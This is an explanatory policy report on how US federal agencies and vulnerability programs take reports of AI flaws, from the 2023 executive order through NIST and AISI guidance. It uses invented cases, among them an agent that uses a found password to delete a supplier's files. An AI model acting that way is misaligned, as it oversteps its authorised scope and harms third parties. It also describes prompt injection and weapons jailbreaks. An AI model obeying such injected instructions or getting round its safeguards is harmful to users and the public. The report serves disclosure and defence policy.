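# How the US federal government has handled reports of AI flaws, from the 2023 executive order to the 2025 AI Action Plan and its aftermath

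## Security vulnerabilities, harmful model behavior and the federal reporting channels

An AI flaw is any defect in an AI system that someone might report, whether a security vulnerability or harmful model behavior. A security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone break into a system, alter it or stop it working. Harmful model behavior is dangerous, discriminatory or unauthorized output or action by a model, whether or not anyone attacked the model. For decades, federal agencies have helped collect reports of security vulnerabilities in ordinary software, pass them to the companies that can fix them and warn everyone else. There was no equally established channel for reporting harmful model behavior when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023.

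In the three years that followed, agencies extended some of the old channels to cover AI and planned new ones. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that July his administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed a new center for sharing AI security information. Did these channels take only reports of security vulnerabilities, or reports of harmful model behavior too, and did the change of administration make a difference? The answer depends partly on how one distinguishes vulnerabilities from harmful behavior, and official definitions differ on this.

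### What counts as a vulnerability

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, lists more than a dozen definitions of "vulnerability" in its public glossary of security terms. Most NIST publications define it as a weakness in an information system, or in its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, that a threat source could exploit or trigger.

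NIST's glossary entry for *information security* lists three properties that security protects, taken from the US Code. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorized limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can get the information reliably and in time. An attacker who copies a customer database breaches confidentiality, one who edits the entries breaches integrity, and one who floods the server until it stops responding breaches availability.

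A chatbot can explain to a member of the public how to build a weapon while all three properties remain intact. The user is authorized to use the service, no private file leaks, no record changes, and the service stays up. The harm lies in what a person can do with the information. Similarly, a model can give worse career advice to women than to men with all three properties intact, and a security engineer could inspect the whole system and find nothing to repair.

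The glossary's definitions of a vulnerability vary widely in breadth. A narrow one covers bugs or exposures that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a broad one covers any mistake in software that permits or causes unintended behavior. The biased career advice does not meet the narrow definition but might well meet the broad one. In practice, whether it counts as a vulnerability depends more on each channel's working rules than on the glossary.

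### Four example flaws

Four invented cases cover most of the ground.

- Flaw A: a company's AI assistant reads incoming email and can run small programs. An attacker sends a message with instructions hidden in it, the model follows them, and the attacker's code runs on the company's server. The technique is prompt injection: text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's.
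- Flaw B: a user words a request in such a way that a chatbot gives weapons instructions. Its developer had trained it to refuse them. An input with that effect is a jailbreak.
- Flaw C: an ordinary user asks an ordinary question and gets a discriminatory or dangerous answer, such as a harmful dose of a medicine. There is no attacker.
- Flaw D: an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, exceeds its authorized scope and damages an outside system. Its operator asks it to clear out old files; it comes across a password for a supplier's server and deletes files there as well. Again there is no attacker.

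Flaw A is a security vulnerability under any of the definitions, because an attacker can read, change or shut down whatever the server holds. The company can repair it in a conventional way, by withdrawing the assistant's permission to run code or by isolating that code from everything else. The model may still be as easy to trick as before, but tricking it no longer gives an attacker access to the server.

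Flaw B is the contested case. The three properties suggest that it is not a vulnerability. But NIST's definition also mentions internal controls, and one can fairly describe a model's training to refuse as a control and the jailbreaking user as a threat source who exploits a weakness in it. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber article for security practitioners, takes this view and calls jailbreaks the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation. Strictly speaking, the jailbreak would then be the exploit, and the vulnerability would be the imperfect training.

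Flaw C involves no attacker, so a report of it has little in common with a security report. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) note that many of the important reports of bias, which tend to surface on social media and in the news, may not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. They add that these flaws are harder to prove. One successful break-in is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, but one bad answer from a model shows little, because the same question may get a good answer the next time. The reporter has to show a pattern that meets some threshold of statistical validity. Cattell and Ghosh therefore propose a separate process, "coordinated flaw disclosure", adapted from the one that security researchers use.

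Flaw D is harder to classify than it looks. It has no attacker, but several of NIST's definitions do not require one. They cover weaknesses that an actor or event may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. The loss of the supplier's files is also a clear breach of integrity and availability, though it happened on the supplier's machine rather than that of the agent's operator. The supplier therefore has a security incident to report, but the defect that caused it is in the agent or in the permissions its operator gave it. A channel for incident reports might receive a report about the deleted files that does not mention the agent.

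### How an ordinary report travels

The usual procedure for reporting a software vulnerability is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw that gives outsiders access to a program tells the vendor privately, so that the vendor can fix it before the public, including criminals, learns of it. If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects products from several vendors, the finder can go to a coordinator, who contacts all the vendors involved.

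The flaw then gets a number in the worldwide catalog of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities maintained by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. Each vulnerability has its own number, so a vendor's notice, a customer's scanning tool and a government warning can all refer to the same flaw. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* calls these identifiers the bedrock of the cybersecurity industry. The program lets many organizations, including large software vendors, issue numbers themselves. Under OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, the company reserves a number and shares it with the reporter while the entry is still private, then lists the confirmed flaw on a public page and credits the reporter by name if the reporter wishes.

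Once a flaw has a number, the vendor prepares a fix before the details are published, and the finder keeps quiet in the meantime. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) puts the customary embargo at a few months, during which finders can still share the details privately with other affected parties. When the embargo ends, the vendor or the coordinator publishes an advisory, and customers install the fix.

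Four sorts of organization support this procedure on or around the federal side:

- NIST writes definitions and guidance, and it runs the National Vulnerability Database, which TechTarget's *vulnerability (information technology)* describes as a government repository that federal agencies use for security management and compliance. It does not chase vendors for repairs.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does the operational work. It takes reports from companies, issues warnings and sponsors much of the machinery, including the CVE Program.
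- The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is the coordinator. It belongs to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, works largely on federal money and has done this job, as Carnegie Mellon University recounts, since 1988.
- An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body through which organizations, usually in one industry such as banking or health care, exchange information about threats. Its members are mostly private, and it passes on warnings without repairing anything itself.

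AI companies have recently begun to take part in this procedure as finders of vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms on which they may assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they discover in other firms' software. They must notify the supplier before going public. If the supplier doesn't issue its own CVE numbers, they may assign one and publish after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so. The phrase "AI vulnerability" can cause confusion here, because it is used both for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software and for flaws in AI itself.

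### AI flaws in the ordinary procedure

The CVE Program does not exclude AI products. Two members of its board explained on the program's podcast, We Speak CVE, that its operating rules are technology neutral (*Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*). The definition of a vulnerability is what limits which AI flaws qualify. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* reproduces the wording that Microsoft follows when it issues CVE numbers: a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Flaw A meets this definition, flaw C does not, and flaw D is hard to fit because of the word "exploited".

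The CVE Program's board was unsure which AI flaws should receive CVE entries. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) from August, a working group on AI considered a security hole in an AI tool a straightforward case. It was less clear whether an entry should cover poor output from an AI product, or bad results when a customer applies a product trained on medical conditions to business problems. Even a clear exploit was difficult to record, because a CVE entry normally lists the affected versions of a product, and the provider of an AI service may update it daily or more often. The group was still collecting cases. The program's later *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record continued discussion of the need for precise guidance to separate vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

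NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues that CVE numbers should be reserved for weaknesses in the frameworks and applications around a model. It says the numbers exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas susceptibility to adversarial queries or poisoned training data is a property of machine learning models in general. A number attached to one model would therefore give its users nothing to act on. This argument depends largely on whether anyone can fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies usually can once they know of one, and that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They cite Google's contrary position that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Resilient Cyber accepts that jailbreaks as a class will never go away but, unlike NVIDIA, concludes that defenders need a standard way to rank them. These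 positions are partly compatible, because a company can block one jailbreak and remain open to the next. A jailbreak may therefore be well worth reporting even if it doesn't merit a permanent catalog number.

A federally sponsored channel has handled flaw B. In April 2025, three months into the new administration, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025), an advisory on two jailbreaks that worked on many of the leading chatbots. The advisory's page carries the line "Sponsored by CISA". CERT/CC closely followed the software routine. After two named people reported the jailbreaks, it notified five developers on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, fifty days after the first notices.

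The jailbreaks did not fit the vulnerability process perfectly. CERT/CC rated them low in severity on their own and based its concern on how widely they worked. It wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and altered their services, but the only statement on the page is from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the supposedly secret system instructions in the reporter's example, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the matter a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. In effect, DeepSeek used the confidentiality test to classify the report. The advisory shows that a coordinator could process a jailbreak with its existing tools, though one advisory does not amount to a policy of accepting reports of harmful model behavior.

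Since July 2026, people have also been able to send such reports to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, a website built by academic and industry researchers. Anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw, vulnerability or incident and send it to developers, government agencies, incident databases or CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts then review the report and arrange disclosure "if warranted". All four example flaws could be reported through the form, but the reviewers could still decide that flaw C doesn't warrant disclosure.

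### Three directions of flow

"Sharing information about AI vulnerabilities" can refer to information moving in any of three directions, and a channel may allow only one of them.

A company that suffers an attack or finds a weakness in its product may tell CISA, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain kinds of threat information. The government shares information with industry through CISA's public alerts, NIST's vulnerability database and closer partnerships such as CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. ISACs pass much of this information to their members and relay warnings between them.

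Outside researchers can also report AI flaws directly to developers without involving the government, and this is where the distinction between security vulnerabilities and harmful model behavior matters most in daily practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the developers' programs in August 2026. They found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from any disclosure programs they have, and ask instead for familiar faults such as data theft or broken logins. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run reward programs for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical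 weapon, he received only an automated reply. Both men have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper hunts for jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, but their account of what the programs exclude is based on published terms.

The two weapons-related programs require a nondisclosure agreement that covers everything a researcher submits, with no end date. A researcher who has signed one and found a working route to weapons instructions needs the developer's consent before telling a federal agency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the programs to make an exception for notifying government bodies. They contrast them with a newer Anthropic program for cyberattack jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5, which anyone may use without signing an agreement and which leaves researchers free to alert other affected developers.

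## October 2023: an executive order that counted harmful outputs as flaws

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Two of its provisions concern reports of AI flaws. Section 3 defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, including harmful model behavior. Section 4.2 required certain developers to report their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department, though this duty was much narrower than the definition, at least at first.

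### Red-teaming beyond security

Section 3(d) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as a structured search for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. It gives four examples of flaws and vulnerabilities: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behavior, limitations, and potential risks from misuse. The examples don't include break-ins, data leaks or outages, but the definition is broad enough to cover them.

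The definition leaves unclear whether a discriminatory answer is a vulnerability or only a flaw. Elsewhere in the order, "vulnerability" has its older meaning, as in Section 4.3, which required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try out AI models that find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. The distinction made little practical difference to red-teaming, because testers were supposed to look for both flaws and vulnerabilities.

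Security professionals had been using the term "red teaming" more narrowly. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that most traditional definitions center on imitating an attacker to test an organization's security. The order's definition required neither an attacker nor a security problem. Geiger and Chopra called it an umbrella term that arguably also covered penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scans, and warned against conflating these because their methods differ. They didn't object to the order's wider aim. Geiger had judged a White House-endorsed event at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference, where participants tried to push language models past their guardrails into discrimination, harmful advice, wrong calculations or abuse. The order counted this kind of testing as red teaming too.

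The definition mattered because other provisions relied on it. The order gave NIST 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines for developers, and section 4.2 let the government demand red-teaming results.

### The reporting duty, step by step

The legal basis for the AI reporting duty was the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information from companies, by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, relies on that section for its other compulsory industry surveys. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes the AI reporting duty as a mandatory industrial base survey too. Commerce could therefore compel answers without a new AI law from Congress.

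Some in Congress thought this stretched the Act too far. At a House hearing, one member asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The member argued that Congress had never authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the Act was for securing critical goods in wartime or an emergency.

The duty fell on companies that were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), worked in many contexts and performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human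 control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using these abilities.

Because "serious risk" is hard to measure in advance, the order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations and covered any model whose training used more. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could revise both thresholds. Harris and Jaikaran noted in April 2024 that most models then in use fell below the general threshold, and cited an estimate that put OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it.

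Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

A developer above the line had to report three kinds of information:

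- its current and planned training work, with the physical and cybersecurity protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, along with the steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

NIST had yet to write that guidance, so in the meantime the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate itself or spread, or make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

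These subjects concern what a model can do. The one on software vulnerabilities is about a model's skill at finding weaknesses in other programs, not weaknesses in the model itself. Security was addressed mainly in the other two items on the list, which required a company to describe its protections but not any particular weakness it had found. In its first form, the channel therefore covered a few severe kinds of harmful model behavior but largely left out ordinary security vulnerabilities in AI products. Discrimination, the first example in section 3(d), was not among the interim subjects.

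Section 4.2 also left these tests up to companies, which only had to report the ones they had run. It gave officials information for judging whether systems were safe, but it set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to stop a release. In public, the White House described a stricter policy. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, told an interviewer that officials wanted to be sure systems were safe before release and that companies had to "meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024).

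### A route from companies to government

Section 4.2 covered only one of the three directions in which information can move, from companies to the federal government. The order gave outside researchers no way to report a dangerous jailbreak. Geiger and Chopra welcomed the attention to harmful outputs but wrote that discussion of independent research was "glaringly missing". They also doubted that testers who probe a model's guardrails had the same legal protection as other security researchers.

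The order also did not tell Commerce to pass anything on to industry. Suppose a developer's red team found a way of wording requests that made its own model give instructions for a biological weapon and would probably work on rivals' models too. The developer had to tell Commerce, but Commerce had no duty to warn the rivals. CERT/CC, by contrast, notified seven developers when it handled two widely effective jailbreaks in 2025. Section 705 would have made a warning from Commerce difficult anyway, because it bars the government from publishing or disclosing confidential survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

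### The four example flaws

Flaw B, the jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, fits the interim duty best of the four example flaws. If a developer above the threshold found it in its own tests and the weapon was biological, the company had to report the result and its response. Instructions for a nerve agent would have fallen outside the interim subjects, even though the definition of a dual-use foundation model includes chemical weapons. A jailbreak that an ordinary user discovered after release did not count as a red-team result unless the company later reproduced it in a test.

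Flaw D, the agent that deletes files on a supplier's server, plausibly counts as the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events. A developer that saw its model do this in testing would probably have had to report it. But the real deletion was an accident in the field, and the business operating the agent had no duty to report unless it was also developing its own model above the threshold.

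The duty probably did not cover Flaw A, the email assistant that runs an attacker's code, even though it is the clearest security vulnerability of the four. Section 3(d) is broad enough to cover a prompt injection test, but none of the interim subjects mentions an attacker taking over a model. The company whose server was affected may also have only bought the model from someone else. That company would have had to use the ordinary channels for software flaws.

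Flaw C is the reverse case. A discriminatory answer appears almost word for word in the definition but not in the interim subjects, so whether developers would have to report one depended on guidance that NIST had yet to write. A harmful dose of medicine might have been reported another way if the error happened in a hospital. According to the White House, the Department of Health and Human Services set up a program under the same order to track harmful incidents involving AI in health care. The program covered incidents because they caused harm, whether or not they involved an attacker or met a computing threshold.

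### What Commerce collected in 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. In remarks quoted in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey as requiring companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data for review. Her description was broader than the order, which covered only models above the threshold.

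Developers did answer the survey. In October 2024 the White House announced that they had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The Department of Commerce gave much the same account. Both statements come from the offices responsible for the program. They show that reports arrived, but they don't name any company or flaw, or mention any action that an official took because of a report.

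BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. If that is right, the red-team results that arrived presumably came either from a few very new models or from companies that reported more in the survey than the threshold required.

The reporting system was designed to be confidential. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at Commerce, called the bureau's surveys under the Act "highly confidential and bespoke" in testimony at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls* (2024). Two days earlier, Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, had filed a public-records request for whatever Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had submitted. The Act's confidentiality clause gave the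 department a strong ground for withholding such records. Companies are likely to be franker about dangerous test results if competitors and reporters can't read them, but confidentiality also kept the results from other developers who might have had the same problem.

### The proposed quarterly rule

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the January survey was conducted only once, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule on September 9, 2024. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the bureau's announcement, referred to the survey as a pilot.

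Under the proposal, which the Federal Register (2024) published two days later, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing BIS. BIS estimated that complying would take all the companies a total of 5,000 hours a year.

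BIS repeated the order's definition of AI red-teaming in full, including its mention of harmful and discriminatory outputs. It kept the general threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center.

The largest change was to the questions, which had to cover the order's three kinds of information and a fourth, which was any other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS listed this fourth kind among the requirements of section 4.2 of the order, but it isn't in that section. With it, BIS could have asked about all four example flaws, including prompt injection, regardless of what a red team had tested. But BIS would have chosen the questions,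 and companies would have had no standing duty to report each flaw as they found it.

BIS's reasons for wanting the information give some idea of what it would have asked. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software would increasingly build on these models. It also warned that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents, that hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model, and that adversaries could use one to develop weapons. This in effect answered the complaint that AI testing had nothing to do with defense production. These concerns cover prompt injection, weapons jailbreaks and runaway agents fairly well, but they give little reason to collect reports of biased career advice. Basing the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act made it enforceable, but also shifted its focus toward national security and away from the broader concerns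 in the order's definition.

The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalized in the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from mid-November. The rule appears never to have taken effect, and Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

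### AISI's part in the October 2024 memorandum

Three months before Biden left office, his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave a larger role to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the institute, part of NIST, during a visit to Britain in 2023. The memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The White House called the memorandum AISI's formal charter and noted that the institute had already begun testing models before release under agreements with two leading developers.

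AISI would run its own tests, whereas section 4.2 depended on tests that companies had chosen to run. Developers could decline AISI's tests. AISI was to assess risks in cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and systems' ability to act autonomously, while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks. AISI's testing was also to address privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression and personal safety, but only "as appropriate". The one testing task with a number and a deadline did not include this second group of risks. It required AISI to seek to test at least two frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, within 180 days and before their release, for abilities that might threaten national security.

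The memorandum also required AISI to tell a model's developer, before release, about the risks it found in those tests and possible remedies. If any agency concluded that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, AISI would be the one to tell the developer. Agencies that ran or funded AI tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. AISI would summarize the findings for the president at least once a year. That summary could cover assessments that others had shared with AISI, potentially including outside researchers, but Biden set up no procedure for receiving those researchers' reports.

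A developer would thus hear about problems in its own model, but the memorandum did not direct AISI to tell that developer's competitors. Biden also asked AISI for general guidance, meant for a wider audience, on managing risks, including the use of models to harass or impersonate people. The only instruction to publish known flaws was limited to security. CISA, the National Security Agency and others were to issue unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known AI cybersecurity vulnerabilities and threats. AISI's deadline for the two model tests was April 22, 2025, three months into the next administration.

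## 2024 to early 2025: what NIST guidance said about reporting AI flaws

Biden's October 2023 executive order left NIST to work out how developers should look for AI flaws and handle the ones they found. Between January 2024 and March 2025, the agency issued four documents that bear on reporting: a profile of the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1), draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1), a supplement on secure software development (SP 800-218A) and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2). The first two recommend that companies accept or pass on reports of harmful model behavior as well as security vulnerabilities. But all four are voluntary, and none set up a federal office to receive reports.

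### Twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

The broadest of the four is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, usually called the Generative AI Profile after its subtitle. Released in July 2024, it adapts a general risk framework, published in January 2023, for models that produce text, images, audio or video. A public working group advised NIST on four subjects, including incident disclosure.

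NIST named twelve risks: weapons information; confabulation (false content stated with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; loss of privacy; environmental damage; harmful bias; unhealthy reliance on or attachment to AI systems; misinformation; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; and untraceable third-party components. Only information security is about security as such, though security teams would recognize parts of several others, especially privacy and third-party components.

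NIST classes prompt injection as an information security risk. It distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types malicious text into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in material the system is likely to retrieve. Researchers had already used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on a remote machine. This is almost exactly flaw A, in which an email assistant runs an attacker's code.

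NIST places jailbreaking under dangerous, violent or hateful content and defines it as manipulating prompts to get around controls on a model's output. That makes flaw B, the jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, primarily a content problem. But NIST adds that such prompts also matter for information security, privacy and weapons information, and it advises companies to check systems regularly for "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". By that wording, a model that users can jailbreak has a vulnerability, even if nobody has broken into a system.

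Flaw C, the harmful or discriminatory answer to an ordinary question, fits under two of the risks, confabulation and harmful bias. NIST's example of confabulation is a false summary of patient records that leads doctors to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Its account of harmful bias includes models that work less well for some groups or languages. NIST also added "inaccurate" outputs to the order's definition of AI red-teaming, which already covered harmful and discriminatory ones.

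The profile has less guidance on flaw D, the agent that deletes a supplier's files. NIST covered only risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. The profile lists autonomous agents among the security concerns to assess, along with data breaches and stolen model weights, but doesn't discuss what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. The deletion would still count as an incident under the definition NIST adopted.

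### Where an incident report would go

An AI incident, on that definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to property, communities or the environment, to the running of critical infrastructure, or to legally protected rights. An incident doesn't require an attacker, so flaws C and D can both produce one. Flaw A produces one when the attacker causes harm. Flaw B can be serious before it has produced any incident, because a researcher may find and report a jailbreak before anyone uses it to build a weapon.

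NIST wrote, "Formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents." It noted that several public databases had appeared, but that their criteria for which incidents to track were ad hoc and, in some cases, based on the amount of media coverage.

Taken literally, NIST's statement is too sweeping. In the same profile, NIST reminds companies to follow existing reporting rules, such as those for medical privacy breaches and autonomous vehicle crashes. The Commerce Department had also surveyed a few developers about their red-team results that year. But each of these covered only one industry, one type of harm or a handful of companies, and the government had no general channel for anyone to report harm from any AI system.

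NIST therefore suggests reporting incidents to other recipients. A company should have procedures for telling "AI actors", meaning the organizations and people who build, deploy or operate AI, and people downstream whom the incident may affect. It can do this through "community or official resources". NIST's examples are the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the CVE Program, NIST's own National Vulnerability Database and an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

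These five resources serve different purposes. A company could try reporting flaw A to the CVE Program or the National Vulnerability Database, the two with US federal backing. Their usual definition of a vulnerability excludes flaw C, so a company reporting that flaw would need the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor, which record harm.

The profile also mentions regulators, but only "where applicable". After an incident, a company should check that it followed its own procedures for informing them. That helps if a law already requires a report, but the profile doesn't specify which agency, if any, would want to hear from a company whose chatbot gives biased career advice.

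NIST also suggested that an incident report include at least an identifier, a title, the reporter, the system or source, the data reported, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. These fields would suit flaw D well but flaw B less well, since a researcher who has only tested a jailbreak has no impact to describe and would have to put the most useful information for the developer, the exact prompt and how often it works, under "description". NIST separately advised companies to record errors and near misses, which might include untested or harmless jailbreaks, but these records would stay inside the company unless it chose to share them.

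Several other suggestions concern people who have a problem to report but didn't build the model:

- A business that buys an AI system can ask for a contract that obliges the vendor to disclose serious incidents. The company with the email assistant in flaw A could use such a clause to learn of attacks on the vendor's other customers.
- Users should have a way to give feedback, with thorough instructions and any means of recourse. Developers who build on someone else's model should evaluate the problematic content that users report and use it in updates.
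- Employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and well-substantiated risk to public safety, should have protection as whistleblowers. NIST did not specify who should receive their reports.

The profile covers all four example flaws to some degree and describes reports from users to companies, from vendors to customers, and from companies to databases. Of the four documents, it covers AI flaws most broadly but is the least specific about who must do what, because NIST wrote it for every organization that develops or uses generative AI and warned that not every action would be relevant to each of them.

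### Misuse guidelines and the term "model flaws"

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers a narrower subject, the deliberate use of a powerful model to harm public safety or national security. The institute published this first draft on July 26, 2024, the executive order's deadline for NIST's red-teaming guidelines, and NIST counts the draft toward that task. The institute published the second draft in January 2025, five days before Trump took office.

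Both drafts set out seven objectives for the companies that first develop a model, with recommended practices under each objective. The sixth, on monitoring and responding to misuse, contains the main advice on reports from outside the company. AISI changed it in three places between the drafts.

The first change expanded who could report. In July, the practice on reporting was about protections for internal reports. Companies should protect and reward people who raised problems related to misuse, and have a formal process for handling concerns from employees and contractors. In January, AISI added the public to that process. It also retitled the practice, which now calls for channels to report both known misuse and problems that could lead to it.

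The second change was to the disclosure policy. Under both drafts, developers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, as software companies do, explaining how people who find a problem should share it with the developer and the public and how the company will respond. The July draft applied the policy to "model safety issues", which it called vulnerabilities. The January draft applied it to "model flaws", a new term that AISI defined as issues that could lead to misuse risk, "such as security vulnerabilities and other model safety issues, including weaknesses in model safeguards".

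With this definition, AISI treated security vulnerabilities and weak safeguards as two types of flaw and put both under the same policy. A researcher would not have to persuade the developer that a jailbreak was a vulnerability before the company accepted the report. DeepSeek objected that the two jailbreaks CERT/CC published in April 2025 were not vulnerabilities, but a developer that followed the January draft would have had a policy for such reports regardless.

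The third change followed from the second. AISI had already recommended bounties for outside researchers who found vulnerabilities. In January it recommended them for model flaws instead and suggested that companies adopt the norms of existing bug bounty programs.

AISI did keep one distinction between jailbreaks and break-ins. A footnote in the January draft separates unauthorized access, which means entering a system without permission, from unauthorized use, which means using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose, as in jailbreaking. This matches the confidentiality, integrity and availability test, under which flaw B is not a security breach. AISI used the distinction to decide which protections a developer needed, and it did not affect whether an outsider could report the problem.

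Flaw B therefore fits these guidelines best. Flaw A fits only in part, because AISI included security vulnerabilities only if they create a risk that someone will misuse the model to harm public safety, and an attack on one company's server may not be serious enough to count. Flaw C is out of scope. The July draft excludes bias, discrimination and hallucination by name. The January draft no longer lists them but still covers only deliberate misuse. It also explicitly excludes accidental harm to public safety, which rules out flaw D. For these excluded risks, AISI referred developers to other guidance, including the Generative AI Profile.

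This narrow scope would also have helped determine what companies had to report under section 4.2 of the order once NIST's guidance replaced the interim subjects. If AISI had finished these guidelines in time, companies would probably have had to report more about jailbreaks and misuse, but they would still have had little reason to report discriminatory answers. The guidelines were still in draft when Trump revoked the order.

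### Safe harbor for outside researchers

A disclosure policy does little to help a researcher who expects the company to sue them or close their account. Testing a model's safeguards usually breaks its terms of service, since the researcher has to ask for things the terms forbid. Both drafts therefore recommend that companies publish a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against outside safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy. AISI also suggested that companies give vetted researchers access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards.

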